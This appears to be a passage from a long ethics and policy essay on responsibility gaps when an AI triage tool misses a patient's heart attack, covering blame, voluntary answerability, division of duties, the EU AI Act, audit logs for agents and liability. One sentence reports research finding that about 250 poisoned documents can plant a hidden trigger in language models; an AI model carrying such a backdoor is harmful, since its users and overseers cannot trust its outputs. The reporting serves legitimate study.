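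This reply assumes that people can tell careful firms from careless ones after the event. Königs admits that this is difficult, because nobody knows exactly how much care a new technology requires, and he expects that some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less. Suppose a test costs a firm $1 million and would prevent harm for which a careless firm would owe $1.5 million. If investigators always notice that a firm skipped the test, running it saves the firm money. If they notice only half the time, skipping it costs the firm on average

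0.5 × 1.5 = $0.75 million,

and a firm that cared only about money would skip it. Blaming careful firms as well would be an unjust way to fix this. Better records and inspections would make carelessness easier to detect.

In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) also accepts that gaps exist and denies that they are a reason to worry about developing or using AI. He argues that current AI raises no kind of concern about responsibility that older technologies did not, and that even where there is a gap, it can be just to punish people, hold them accountable or expect reparations from them. In a 2025 paper he also calls the gap inevitable. In this version of the triage case, accountability and reparations make sense, but punishment is much harder to justify. Punishing careless people may deter carelessness, but punishing this nurse would mainly teach other nurses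 to ignore an accurate tool.

Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. Nobody can sensibly say that a calamity occurred but wasn't bad. Königs anticipated this objection and says that if the definition includes being a problem, he would deny that gaps exist, so their disagreement is partly about how to define the term.

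Their disagreement about autonomy has more substance. Demirtas compares a soldier who uses an AI system with due care to one who shoots an arrow with due care and happens to kill someone. Champagne instead compares the system to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires little cowboys who choose their own direction. The film's detective throws the gun away, and Champagne thinks there is a case for doing the same with autonomous AI. But a police officer who knew about the cowboys and fired the gun near bystanders would be reckless, so someone would be to blame. The example therefore supports Königs. The triage tool is also closer to the arrow than to the cowboys, because it has no goals of its own.

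A more serious problem with accepting the gap is that the family has only the hospital's word that everyone was careful. Without an inquiry, they cannot tell whether negligence caused the death.

The family may also want someone punished. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want retribution for a harm that a robot caused, but no one is a proper target for it. They may then find a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. Königs thinks that the law should not cater to the desire for retribution. He also finds it odd to wish that more people were blameworthy just so that others could blame them. He seems right on both counts, but people can strongly want retribution without a good reason. In the triage case they would probably blame the nurse, as people have blamed other operators who were closest to an accident. If the hospital believes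 that she did nothing wrong, it should say so publicly and early.

### Leaving tragic choices to machines

In 2022 Danaher argued that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome when people face tragic choices, in which even the right decision harms someone. Suppose a nurse must choose which of two patients sees the only free doctor first, and the one who waits may die. According to Da Silva, Danaher describes three ways of dealing with such a choice. People can deny that it is tragic, make it themselves and live with the consequences, or delegate it to another person or a machine. Each is appropriate in some cases. Delegating to a machine spares the nurse distress that the machine does not feel, and it may also help people do what they ought to do but find unbearable.

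This relief could matter a great deal to someone who faces such choices every week. But the hospital would still be responsible for the choices made with the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses Ezio Di Nucci's view that responsibility stays with whoever delegates a task. If clinicians use a program to allocate scarce resources by weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. The nurse no longer has to choose between two people in front of her, but her managers have to defend the rule the tool applies. They at least have time to think about it and can ask patients what they consider fair. Susienka, who thinks a person must bear the weight of grave decisions, would object that the patient who has to wait is owed more than a rule.

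Danaher's argument does not apply to the woman with the two medicines. A doctor could have seen her without neglecting anyone else. The tool got a fact wrong, and nobody benefited from being spared that decision.

### Answering for a harm without being to blame

Bernard Williams used the example of a blameless lorry driver who kills a child to describe a feeling he called agent-regret. A bystander may be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, and he may want to make amends in a way the bystander does not. People will rightly try to console him by saying that it was not his fault, but Williams thought they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

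The nurse would probably feel agent-regret, but the engineers who trained the tool probably would not, since they never met the woman and may not hear of her death. Agent-regret is therefore a poor guide to who should respond, because it tends to be strongest in the person closest to the harm, who may have had little influence over the tool.

In a 2012 paper, David Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. The driver is not responsible for the child's death, but he can take responsibility for it by apologising, explaining himself and trying to make amends. Enoch thinks morality can require this of him. Enoch applies the idea to things on the edge of a person's agency, including the unlucky results of their actions.

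But can someone become responsible for something just by deciding to? People can create some obligations at will, such as by promising. Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can make herself answerable for harm caused by an AI system in much the same way, even after the harm has occurred. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier gone further, proposing that someone could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. Their main example was a military commander.

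As Da Silva explains, Kiener thinks such proposals face a dilemma. If the commander did nothing wrong, she is not blameworthy, and volunteering cannot make her so. If she did something wrong, she was already blameworthy, and volunteering changes nothing. Enoch also denies that people can choose to accept blame. The dilemma seems to rule out taking on blame, but not taking on answerability, because a person can owe an explanation without having done wrong. Someone at the hospital could therefore tell the family, "I will find out what happened and answer your questions," and would then be obligated to do so.

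Da Silva asks whether a newly appointed chief executive can genuinely apologise for conduct she had no part in. She has no conduct of her own to apologise for, but she can speak for the hospital, which did treat the woman, and unlike the nurse, she can commit it to changes.

### A proposal to share responsibility for medical AI

Lang and colleagues develop these ideas for medicine, using a very similar case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is confident that it is benign. He may have been wrong in earlier disagreements with it, so he defers and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement.

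They argue that the radiologist is not to blame for the error, but that he, his hospital and the system's developers should all volunteer to take on some of the responsibility for it that would otherwise fall to no one. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's results to patients and make amends for past harm. Programmers and their companies would try to anticipate errors and correct the system after one occurs.

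Lang and colleagues argue that blameless people should do this because they chose to use a system they could not fully understand. Adopting the system may be the right decision, since doctors without it are left with their own mistakes and biases. But doctors who use it lose some insight into the reasons for a diagnosis, and those who decide to adopt it accept its foreseeable drawbacks. Lang and colleagues also fear that developers who never answer for errors will become callous and that clinicians will start to approve the system's recommendations without checking them.

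The tasks they give to developers are difficult to reconcile with the principle they use to identify the gaps, which is that people ought to do something only if they can. Nobody could have anticipated what the two medicines would do, so the firm cannot acquire a duty to have anticipated it by volunteering. But it can take on a duty to keep looking, for example by collecting reports of strange cases from every hospital that uses the tool.

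With correction, Lang and colleagues are too pessimistic about what is possible. They say that nobody can determine why an opaque system misdiagnosed a patient, or explicitly instruct it not to repeat the error. But the triage firm could rerun the woman's record with one of the medicines removed. If the rating changed, the firm could tell hospitals that same day to send anyone taking both medicines straight to a doctor. (If the rating did not change because the tool never used her medicines, that would also be a clue.)

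Correcting an error also matters to the family of the person it harmed. Lang and colleagues cite a New York hospital that mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy in 2012, shortly before he died of sepsis. The hospital introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists. The change was meant to protect later patients, but Lang and colleagues think the hospital also owed it to the boy and his family.

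Lang and colleagues suggest that a person apologising can say "it was my fault" as an offer to settle the matter, without believing it. This seems unwise in a hospital, because the family wants to know what happened and would be told something false, and the statement might later be used against the nurse in a disciplinary hearing. Lang and colleagues write a better apology for the radiologist in their own example. He says what technology he relied on, what he failed to recommend and what harm followed, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty to protect the patient's health.

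Even this might encourage a family to sue. Lang and colleagues reply that an accurate system reduces errors overall, so clinicians should still be better off. In the hospitals where a tool cuts missed emergencies from 200 to 100 a year, this is true unless apologising at least doubles the share of families who sue. If 10 per cent sued before, the hospitals faced 20 lawsuits a year, and they would face that many again only if 20 per cent sued. The reply doesn't work for the software firm, because no one sued it over the nurses' mistakes before it sold the tool. Every lawsuit over the tool's mistakes is an extra cost to the firm, so it has more reason than the hospitals to stay silent.

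### If they decline

An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Not doing such an act is usually not wrong. Lang and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen the idea of "forced supererogation", in which there is no acceptable middle course. Doing the act is especially praiseworthy, and not doing it is wrong but not blameworthy. They think taking responsibility for an AI system's errors is like this.

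If so, the hospital and the firm could both refuse to speak to the family, and the family would be wronged without being able to blame anyone for it. The refusal would then create a second responsibility gap.

But the refusal does not seem blameless. Lang and colleagues call it blameless for the reasons they have already given, but those reasons apply to the medical error, which nobody could foresee or control. The managers have neither excuse for refusing to talk, because they know the woman has died and her family is asking why, and they are able to answer. The nurse might have a good excuse if she could lose her job for talking. An organisation that could answer with little harm to itself has no good excuse, and the family can fairly blame it for its silence.

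Relying on volunteers also tends to place the burden on the wrong people. A conscientious nurse may come forward while the firm follows its lawyers' advice and says nothing. The hospital could reduce this risk by agreeing on responsibilities with the firm before it buys the tool. For example, the firm could agree to investigate any death in which the tool played a part, and the hospital could promise patients that it will explain its decisions. Both would still be acting voluntarily, since either could turn down the deal. But once they had agreed, refusing to answer would break a promise, and others could blame them for that even if no one was to blame for the death. Champagne also thinks that pressure on companies has to come before they release an autonomous machine, because afterwards they can deny any link to what it did.

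### Owing something because of a connection

The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals are morally required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. He bases this on what he calls moral entanglement, the idea that what a person should take responsibility for depends on how closely the event is bound up with who they are as a moral agent. For example, a father whose child breaks a neighbour's window despite good supervision has done nothing wrong, but he would be failing as a father if he told the neighbour that the window had nothing to do with him. So he apologises and pays for the glass.

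On this view, the family can expect an answer from the tool's makers without waiting for someone to volunteer one. The view applies more clearly to the software firm than to the laboratory, whose staff never set out to sort patients. It is harder to apply within the firm. An engineer who worked on the tool for two years is more entangled with it than a colleague who spent a week on its login page, but it is unclear how much involvement is enough. Caring for patients is also central to who nurses and doctors are, so they may be more entangled with the woman's death than any engineer. Entanglement therefore gives both the firm and the hospital a reason to answer, but it doesn't settle which should speak to the family first.

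The political theorist Iris Marion Young spread responsibility much more widely. She was writing about workers exploited in factories that supply the world market, and *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies her work to AI. Young thought that when people look only for a culprit, everyone involved can excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know, were doing what their employer wanted, or were powerless against the market. On her "social connection model", everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not depend on guilt. Manufacturers, governments, shoppers and even the exploited workers all have some of it, in forms and degrees that depend on their position and power.

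Buddeberg finds similar conditions in the AI industry. She uses field research by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant to describe people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data on short contracts, with very long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Few users of AI systems know about this work. Buddeberg combines Young's model with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. In her view, people should question the rules by which they judge AI as well as check whether developers have followed them.

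Young's model does not seem to apply to the woman's death, because one freak reaction to two medicines is not a structural injustice. But suppose that both medicines treat an illness found mainly among poor migrants, whom drug companies seldom include in trials. The reaction was then unforeseeable partly because nobody with money had thought these patients worth studying. The firm and the hospital met every accepted standard of care, but those standards were part of the problem. Neither agent-regret nor an apology from the hospital would address that, while Young's model would direct attention to who gets studied and who decides.

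However, the model does not specify who should answer the family. The patients who benefit from shorter queues are connected to the death, as are the taxpayers who fund the hospital. The family may also share responsibility for changing how research is done. Young's reason, though it sounds cruel, is that victims often have the strongest motive to change things and knowledge that others lack. The parents of the boy who died of sepsis campaigned for better rules, and New York State adopted new ones in 2013. Buddeberg notes that victims often need support from more privileged people to succeed.

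Young also suggested that people decide what to do by considering their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. A health ministry or a large AI laboratory has more power than a nurse, so on that basis it ought to do much more. These considerations help to rank the parties, but they don't determine who should telephone the family or study the two medicines. Buddeberg thinks many people are guided mainly by personal interest, so they may not act on a shared responsibility unless someone turns it into particular jobs.

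### What each response restores

None of these responses restores culpability, and none should, because nobody in this version of the case did wrong. Da Silva doubts that practical measures such as compensation schemes fill a responsibility gap, since treating people as if they were responsible does not make them so. This is a fair objection to the claim that such measures close the gap, but the family can still get much of what it needs while the gap remains. The responses differ in what they do for the other three kinds of responsibility.

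| Response | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the gap | Allowed, but left to the people involved | Needed to confirm that everyone took care, but not provided | The duty of care remains |
| Delegating tragic choices | Moves from the nurse to whoever chose the rule | Unchanged | Stays with whoever sets the rule |
| Taking responsibility voluntarily | Restored if someone accepts it | Not restored, since no one can compel a volunteer | Restored if developers agree to correct the tool |
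| Moral entanglement | Owed by the tool's makers | Not restored | Owed by the makers, but not divided among them |
| Social connection | Not restored for a particular death | Citizens can press for it | Shared by everyone, in different degrees |

Public accountability is the weakest column, because an apology cannot replace a coroner who can compel the managers to attend. The family would have more reason to believe a finding that nobody was at fault if it came from the coroner rather than the hospital, and the finding would give the nurse some protection against becoming a scapegoat.

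Active responsibility is the most urgent kind, since other patients may be taking the same two medicines. The hospital knows about the death, the firm can rerun the record and the laboratory can examine the model. Unless they have agreed beforehand who does what, each may wait for the others to start.

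## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and data providers

The hospital, the software firm, the laboratory and the data company need a principle for dividing duties before anyone is harmed. A duty could go to whoever controls a risk, whoever knows about it, whoever profits from it, or whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the original triage case, in which the tool missed 40 per cent of heart attacks among patients with atypical symptoms, these principles would place the duty on different parties.

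### Control, knowledge, profit and cost

The firm controls the tool's design and can retrain the tool or change the cutoff score that separates urgent from non-urgent cases. The hospital controls how staff use the tool and could start sending every patient with nausea and exhaustion to a doctor tonight. If we assign the duty based on control, both therefore have it, and each can wait for the other to act.

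Dividing duties according to knowledge would put more of them on the data company, which may be the only party aware that its records under-report these symptoms. Like the knowledge condition for blame, this principle has to cover what a party could and should have known. Otherwise, the company could avoid duties by never looking for gaps.

The argument from profit is that people who gain from a risk should carry its burdens. The laboratory may earn more than the other three combined, though very little of its income comes from triage. It could sensibly help pay for tests, but it would be a poor choice to run them because it has never seen an emergency patient's record.

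The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The same idea can guide the division of duties before an accident, but which party can act most cheaply depends on how many customers the developer has. Suppose a firm that sells an AI system to hospitals could measure the system's miss rate for atypical patients for €60,000, and a hospital could do it on its own patients for €20,000. If the firm has one customer, the hospital can test more cheaply. If it has 40, the hospitals would together spend €800,000, so the firm should run the test once for all of them. Cost estimates can also leave out burdens on staff. If a nurse has to double-check the system's ratings during her breaks, the extra work looks free to the hospital.

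The principles conflict mainly when people expect one of them to settle the whole matter. Preventing this death would have required several jobs. The data company knows about the gap in its records, so it should disclose that gap. The firm can test on behalf of all its customers, so it should count the misses, and the price of the tool can cover the testing. The hospital decides where patients go, so it should act on the count. Someone also has to notice when one of these jobs is not getting done. The firm is probably best placed to do this because it deals with the other three.

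*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, supports having a lead party of this kind before a product reaches the market, because it avoids duplicated work. After release, when unforeseen harms are likely, the paper considers rigid roles counterproductive and favors accountability across the whole chain. The hospital may hear of a death before the firm does, which is a reason to share accountability, but each party still needs specific tasks.

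| Party | Duties before harm occurs | What it must tell, and whom |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider (the data company) | Check where the records came from, whether it may license them, and whom they cover badly | The firm: sources, labelling rules, missing groups and symptoms, later corrections |
| Model developer (the laboratory) | Test the model's general abilities and failures, and set limits on its use | The firm: known failures, uses it has not tested, changes in each version |
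| Product developer (the software firm) | Test the tool for its actual purpose, count groups separately and keep logs | The hospital: miss rates by group, patients for whom staff should not rely on the tool, the effect of each update |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Check the tool on its own patients, follow up those it sends home, and give nurses time, training and authority | Nurses: the tool's weak points. Patients: the tool's part in their care. The firm: misses and near misses |

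The hospital's reports to the firm matter as much as the information the firm sends the hospital, because evidence of failure mostly appears in the emergency department. The firm then has to pass on anything that concerns the records or the model. Each party must also present its information in a way the recipient can use. A firm that put the 40 per cent figure on page 212 of a manual would not have effectively informed the nurse.

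Real supply chains are often messier than the table shows. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes them as far more complex and changeable than the roles in European law. A hospital that rewrites the tool's standing instructions, for example, is doing some of the product developer's work and should test the result as a product developer would.

### Four kinds of data provider

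Data providers include licensors, labellers, authors of scraped text and people whose records end up in a dataset, and these groups have very little in common. A data company could accept duties in a contract, but many of the people whose data train AI systems could not.

Data licensors choose what to sell, earn money from it and can examine it first, so buyers can reasonably expect an accurate description of the data, including any gaps. But licensors can't always judge whether the data suit the buyer's purpose. Hospital billing records, for example, may list the diagnosis charged for but omit half the symptoms. That would be fine for a study of costs but dangerous for triage. The licensor should therefore explain how the records were compiled, and the buyer should work out whether they suit its purpose.

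Labellers supply the answers that a model learns to imitate, but they seldom write the labelling rules. Suppose the firm's guidelines tell labellers to mark a patient urgent only if she has chest pain. A labeller who follows them helps cause the model to miss urgent patients without chest pain, but whoever wrote the guidelines had a much better chance to prevent the error. Labellers should work honestly, and the firm should give them a way to report cases that the rules handle badly. The firm should also keep a record of their disagreements. If two labellers mark a nauseous patient not urgent and a third marks her urgent, recording only the majority label discards the third labeller's warning.

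A woman who described her mother's heart attack on a forum in 2009 was writing for other worried families and had no duty to make her post suitable for software that did not yet exist. But developers who scrape her post owe her at least some respect for her wishes about its use.

Patients whose records a company licenses are also owed duties rather than owing them, above all privacy and arguably a say in how others use the records. Respecting their choices can make the tool less safe for future patients, because it can make the tool's miss rate harder to estimate. Suppose half of the 100 atypical patients in the firm's test had refused to take part, and the tool missed 20 of the remaining 50. The plausible range for the miss rate would widen from about 31–50 per cent to 28–54 per cent. If the patients who refused differed from those who agreed, the estimate could also be biased in a way that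 the range would not show.

In paragraph 108 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo treats data as a shared good. The triage records fit this view well, because it takes many records together to learn how women's heart attacks differ. A data company then looks more like a steward than an owner, with duties to future patients as well as to its customers. But calling data shared does not settle who may use them, and a developer could invoke the same idea to justify scraping everything. A patients' trust or a public body could guard against that by attaching conditions, such as requiring anyone who trains a medical tool on the records to publish its miss rates by group.

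### Why the link to data is the weakest

Data providers are the hardest parties to hold to any duty, partly because each item they supply usually has so little effect. If the firm trained its tool on a million records, removing one would almost never change a rating. Sabotage is an exception. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number required did not rise noticeably with model size.

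To measure one record's influence directly, the firm would have to train the tool again without it, and a million records would need a million training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the influence of a record *z* on an output *f* with a formula from statistics:

influence of *z* on *f* ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The term ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the model's error on the record would change if the model's internal numbers shifted slightly, and ∇*f* describes how the output would change. *H* describes the curvature of the overall training error at the model's current numbers. For a model with a billion of these numbers, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

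In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how training passages influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that typical outputs drew on many passages rather than memorising a handful. But Juhan Bae and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, for neural networks, such estimates often differ from the results of retraining the model without the passage. OLMoTrace, a simpler tool released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between an output and the training text within seconds. It needs access to the complete training data, and a match does not prove that the passage caused the output.

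A more basic limit is that all these methods can only trace the influence of items in the dataset, whereas the triage error came largely from symptoms that nobody had written down. The firm would have found the gap by comparing its records with what doctors already knew about women's heart attacks.

Records of where data came from also get lost as people copy, merge and relabel datasets. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information for over 70 per cent of them and often got the rest wrong. Many people whose data is used never agreed to contribute it, so they have no contract that they could enforce or be held to.

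Researchers have tried to strengthen this link with documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed a document modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's properties and limits. A dataset's creators use it to record why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what uses suit it, who maintains it and whether any information is missing. An honest answer on missing information might have alerted the triage firm, but only if the data company knew about the gap and someone at the firm read the sheet. Text scraped from the whole web is too large to read, and the developer who decides to train on it is usually the only party able to test for the consequences.

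### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act also places its main duties on the developer, which it calls the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The firm is the provider of the triage tool, and the laboratory is that of the model. The Act has no separate role for data providers in the sense used here.

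*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the Act's strict rules cover the tool. The firm must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for gaps and biases, build in automatic logging and design the tool so that people can oversee it. RGPD's *Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups where appropriate, so a firm that disclosed only the overall miss rate of 5.8 per cent would probably fall short.

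artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's side. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and check any input data it controls. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short for a family that takes a year to learn that software was involved.

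Almost none of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026, also set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it | In force in December 2026? |
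|---|---|---|
| Data quality, logging, instructions, design for oversight | Product developer | No, from December 2027 |
| Trained overseers, monitoring, suspension, incident reports | Deployer | No, from December 2027 |
| Written agreements with suppliers, help for a new provider | Developers and their suppliers | No, from December 2027 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Model developer | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
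| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Developers and deployers | Yes, since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |

If the tool counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, it also belongs to a second category, whose rules start in August 2028. The earlier date seems to apply, since the high-risk list names triage, but the provision on dates doesn't cover tools in both categories. Medical device law, data protection law and the hospital's ordinary duty of care apply in the meantime.

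The postponement leaves a gap even after 2027. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm could therefore keep selling a weak triage tool unchanged, while a competitor that redesigned its tool to catch atypical heart attacks would have to meet every requirement.

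Parties can also change roles. Under activemind.legal's *Article 25*, a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of service could cut off the information that the new provider needs most.

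Another rule may help the triage firm. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A labelling company supplies a service, but the rule doesn't mention datasets, so a company that licenses records could argue that it isn't covered.

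*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The triage firm both fine-tunes and integrates the laboratory's model, so it depends on what the laboratory discloses. The laboratory must already document the model for firms that build on it, respect authors' reservations of rights and publish a summary of its training content. From the summary, the woman who wrote about her mother might learn that the laboratory had scraped her forum, but not whether it had used her post.

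The Omnibus also lets hospitals, as well as developers, process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, though it does not require hospitals to look for it. In December 2026, the firm and the hospital may therefore legally search for the tool's blind spot, but the Act does not yet require either of them to do so.

### Provenance records and certified audits for AI agents

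Dividing duties becomes harder when AI agents combine parts from many suppliers while they run. Imagine a clinic whose agent uses one add-on to read patients' files and another to send messages. Each passes its own safety review, but together they send a patient's diagnosis to her employer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for such a harm without a continuous record of how the parts interacted. They define each party's causal contribution as

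the probability of the harm as things happened − its probability with that party's relevant decisions removed.

A party bears responsibility in proportion to this number, but only if a reasonably well-informed party in its role should have foreseen the harm. Because this standard is objective, a company cannot avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and certification bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

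Suppose the leak had a 50 per cent chance of happening. That chance would have been 10 per cent if the clinic had restricted the agent's permissions, and 30 per cent if the maker of the messaging add-on had chosen safer settings, so the clinic's contribution is 0.4 and the maker's is 0.2. If both should have foreseen the leak, the clinic bears twice as much responsibility as the maker. But the rules allow the two to bear all of it, in shares of two-thirds and one-third, and also allow shares of 0.4 and 0.2, with 0.4 left for institutions. They also don't settle who bears the remainder if the regulators did everything that anyone could expect of them.

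The measure also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. If each add-on would have leaked the diagnosis on its own, removing one changes nothing, so each maker's contribution is measured as zero. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) avoids this by using a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which gives each maker a score of one half.

Audita is an audit system for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states its intended effect. The system seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter without detection. After harm occurs, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest. It then reruns the episode without each suspected cause to check that the risk falls. The verdict reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show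 that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference to the harm.

Better evidence is badly needed for assigning responsibility when AI agents fail. Du and Chen cite an earlier benchmark on which the best methods that use a language model to judge logs identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. In tests on agents solving maths problems, the attribution method Audita reduced attribution errors roughly threefold. On a benchmark modelled on robot accidents, it correctly identified the responsibility that the researchers had built into the cases and assigned no responsibility for genuine accidents.

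Its guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun every component exactly, all influence between parties passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. A hospital that rents a model it cannot rerun exactly would get a statistical check instead. If a manager tells a nurse in the corridor to speed up the queue, the channel does not record the instruction.

Records make a table of duties enforceable, but people have to write the table, because even a perfect record of what happened does not show who should have acted. Audita finds a party culpable only if it broke a duty that someone had registered beforehand. If nobody had registered a duty to count the triage tool's misses among atypical patients, the audit would not find anyone culpable for failing to count them. The choice of training data also came months before the tool rated its first patient, so a log of that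 night would not contain it.

### Whether autonomous agents make a full division impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a proof that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no division of responsibility among individual people and AI agents can satisfy four requirements:

- **Attributability:** nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they did nothing to cause.
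- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the whole.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another, as when a model suggests a diagnosis, a second model recommends a treatment, and a doctor's corrections go back to the first. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They call the lowest result *Λ*. They argue that for some outcomes only members of the loop are causes, and that none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. With *n* members, the shares can total at most

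*n* × (1 − *Λ*).

Completeness requires the total, *n*(1 − *Λ*), to reach 1, so the requirements conflict once *Λ* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three with *Λ* at 0.7, the total is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

The paper's own examples are less alarming. Its hospital model has a *Λ* of 0.175, so the total could reach 2.475, which is far more than enough. A group of trading agents comes close to the limit at 1.137. The theorem doesn't apply where officials review AI drafts and nothing flows back to the AI systems within the same decision. Simulations of 3,000 invented systems agree with the mathematics, but Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that they don't test whether the mathematics describes real systems.

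Real institutions do not need all four requirements, and the foreseeability requirement seems plainly too strict. If managers know that a tool misses an emergency in one of every 2,000 patients, they foresee a 0.05 per cent chance of a miss for the next patient. The rule would cap each manager's share of responsibility at 0.05 per cent, so four managers together could bear only 0.2 per cent. That conflicts with the completeness requirement even when no autonomous agent or loop is involved. The driver with epilepsy would likewise bear very little responsibility, because a seizure on any single journey is unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a fair division always exists below their threshold avoids this problem only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1.

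The step from autonomy to foresight is also doubtful. Someone who knows nothing about a machine's inner state may still know that it fails nine times in ten. The proof sketch shows that a person has limited information about an autonomous agent's private state, but this does not establish its conclusion that the person can assign the outcome only a limited probability.

The completeness requirement assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided. Kiener rejects this assumption, and Audita does not rely on it. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the requirement with the legal rule that each of several defendants can owe the full amount for a harm they caused together. But under that rule the shares add up to more than the whole, so the example counts against them. They also consider relaxing the requirement. If institutions could leave half of the responsibility unassigned, the threshold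 for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

Attributability is a sound requirement for blame, but not for every duty. A regulator or a hospital's safety officer can have a duty to investigate a death they did nothing to cause. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole is required to have contributed to the outcome.

The paper still identifies a real danger in tight loops, where staff and software adapt to each other faster than anyone can follow. It recommends keeping AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same decision. In the triage case, the firm could stop the tool from learning from nurses' overrides until someone had tested the new version on patients with and without chest pain.

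## What liability law assigns, and to whom

A list of duties does little for the dead woman's family unless a court can make someone pay. Their lawyer would probably consider claims for negligence, strict product liability and vicarious liability. The usual requirements for each are below, though the details vary between countries.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What opacity makes hard to prove |
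|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care and was careless, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | What a careful developer would have foreseen, and whether more care would have changed the output |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm, even if nobody was careless | That the output came from a defect and was not an error that a good product would also make |
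| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a legal wrong at work, even if the employer was careful | That the employee should have noticed the system's mistake |

### The triage case under each claim

In the original triage case, the family could argue that the software firm was negligent in not warning the hospital that the tool missed 40 per cent of heart attacks among patients with atypical symptoms. They would not have to show how the model weighed nausea, but they would need the firm's test results, which it might refuse to hand over without a court order.

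The hospital may have been negligent too, if it bought the tool without asking for figures by group. A court would compare the nurse with a competent nurse who knew as little about the tool as she did, and would probably clear her. The data company never dealt with the woman, so it could deny that it owed her a duty of care. The laboratory could say it had no reason to expect anyone to use its model in an emergency department.

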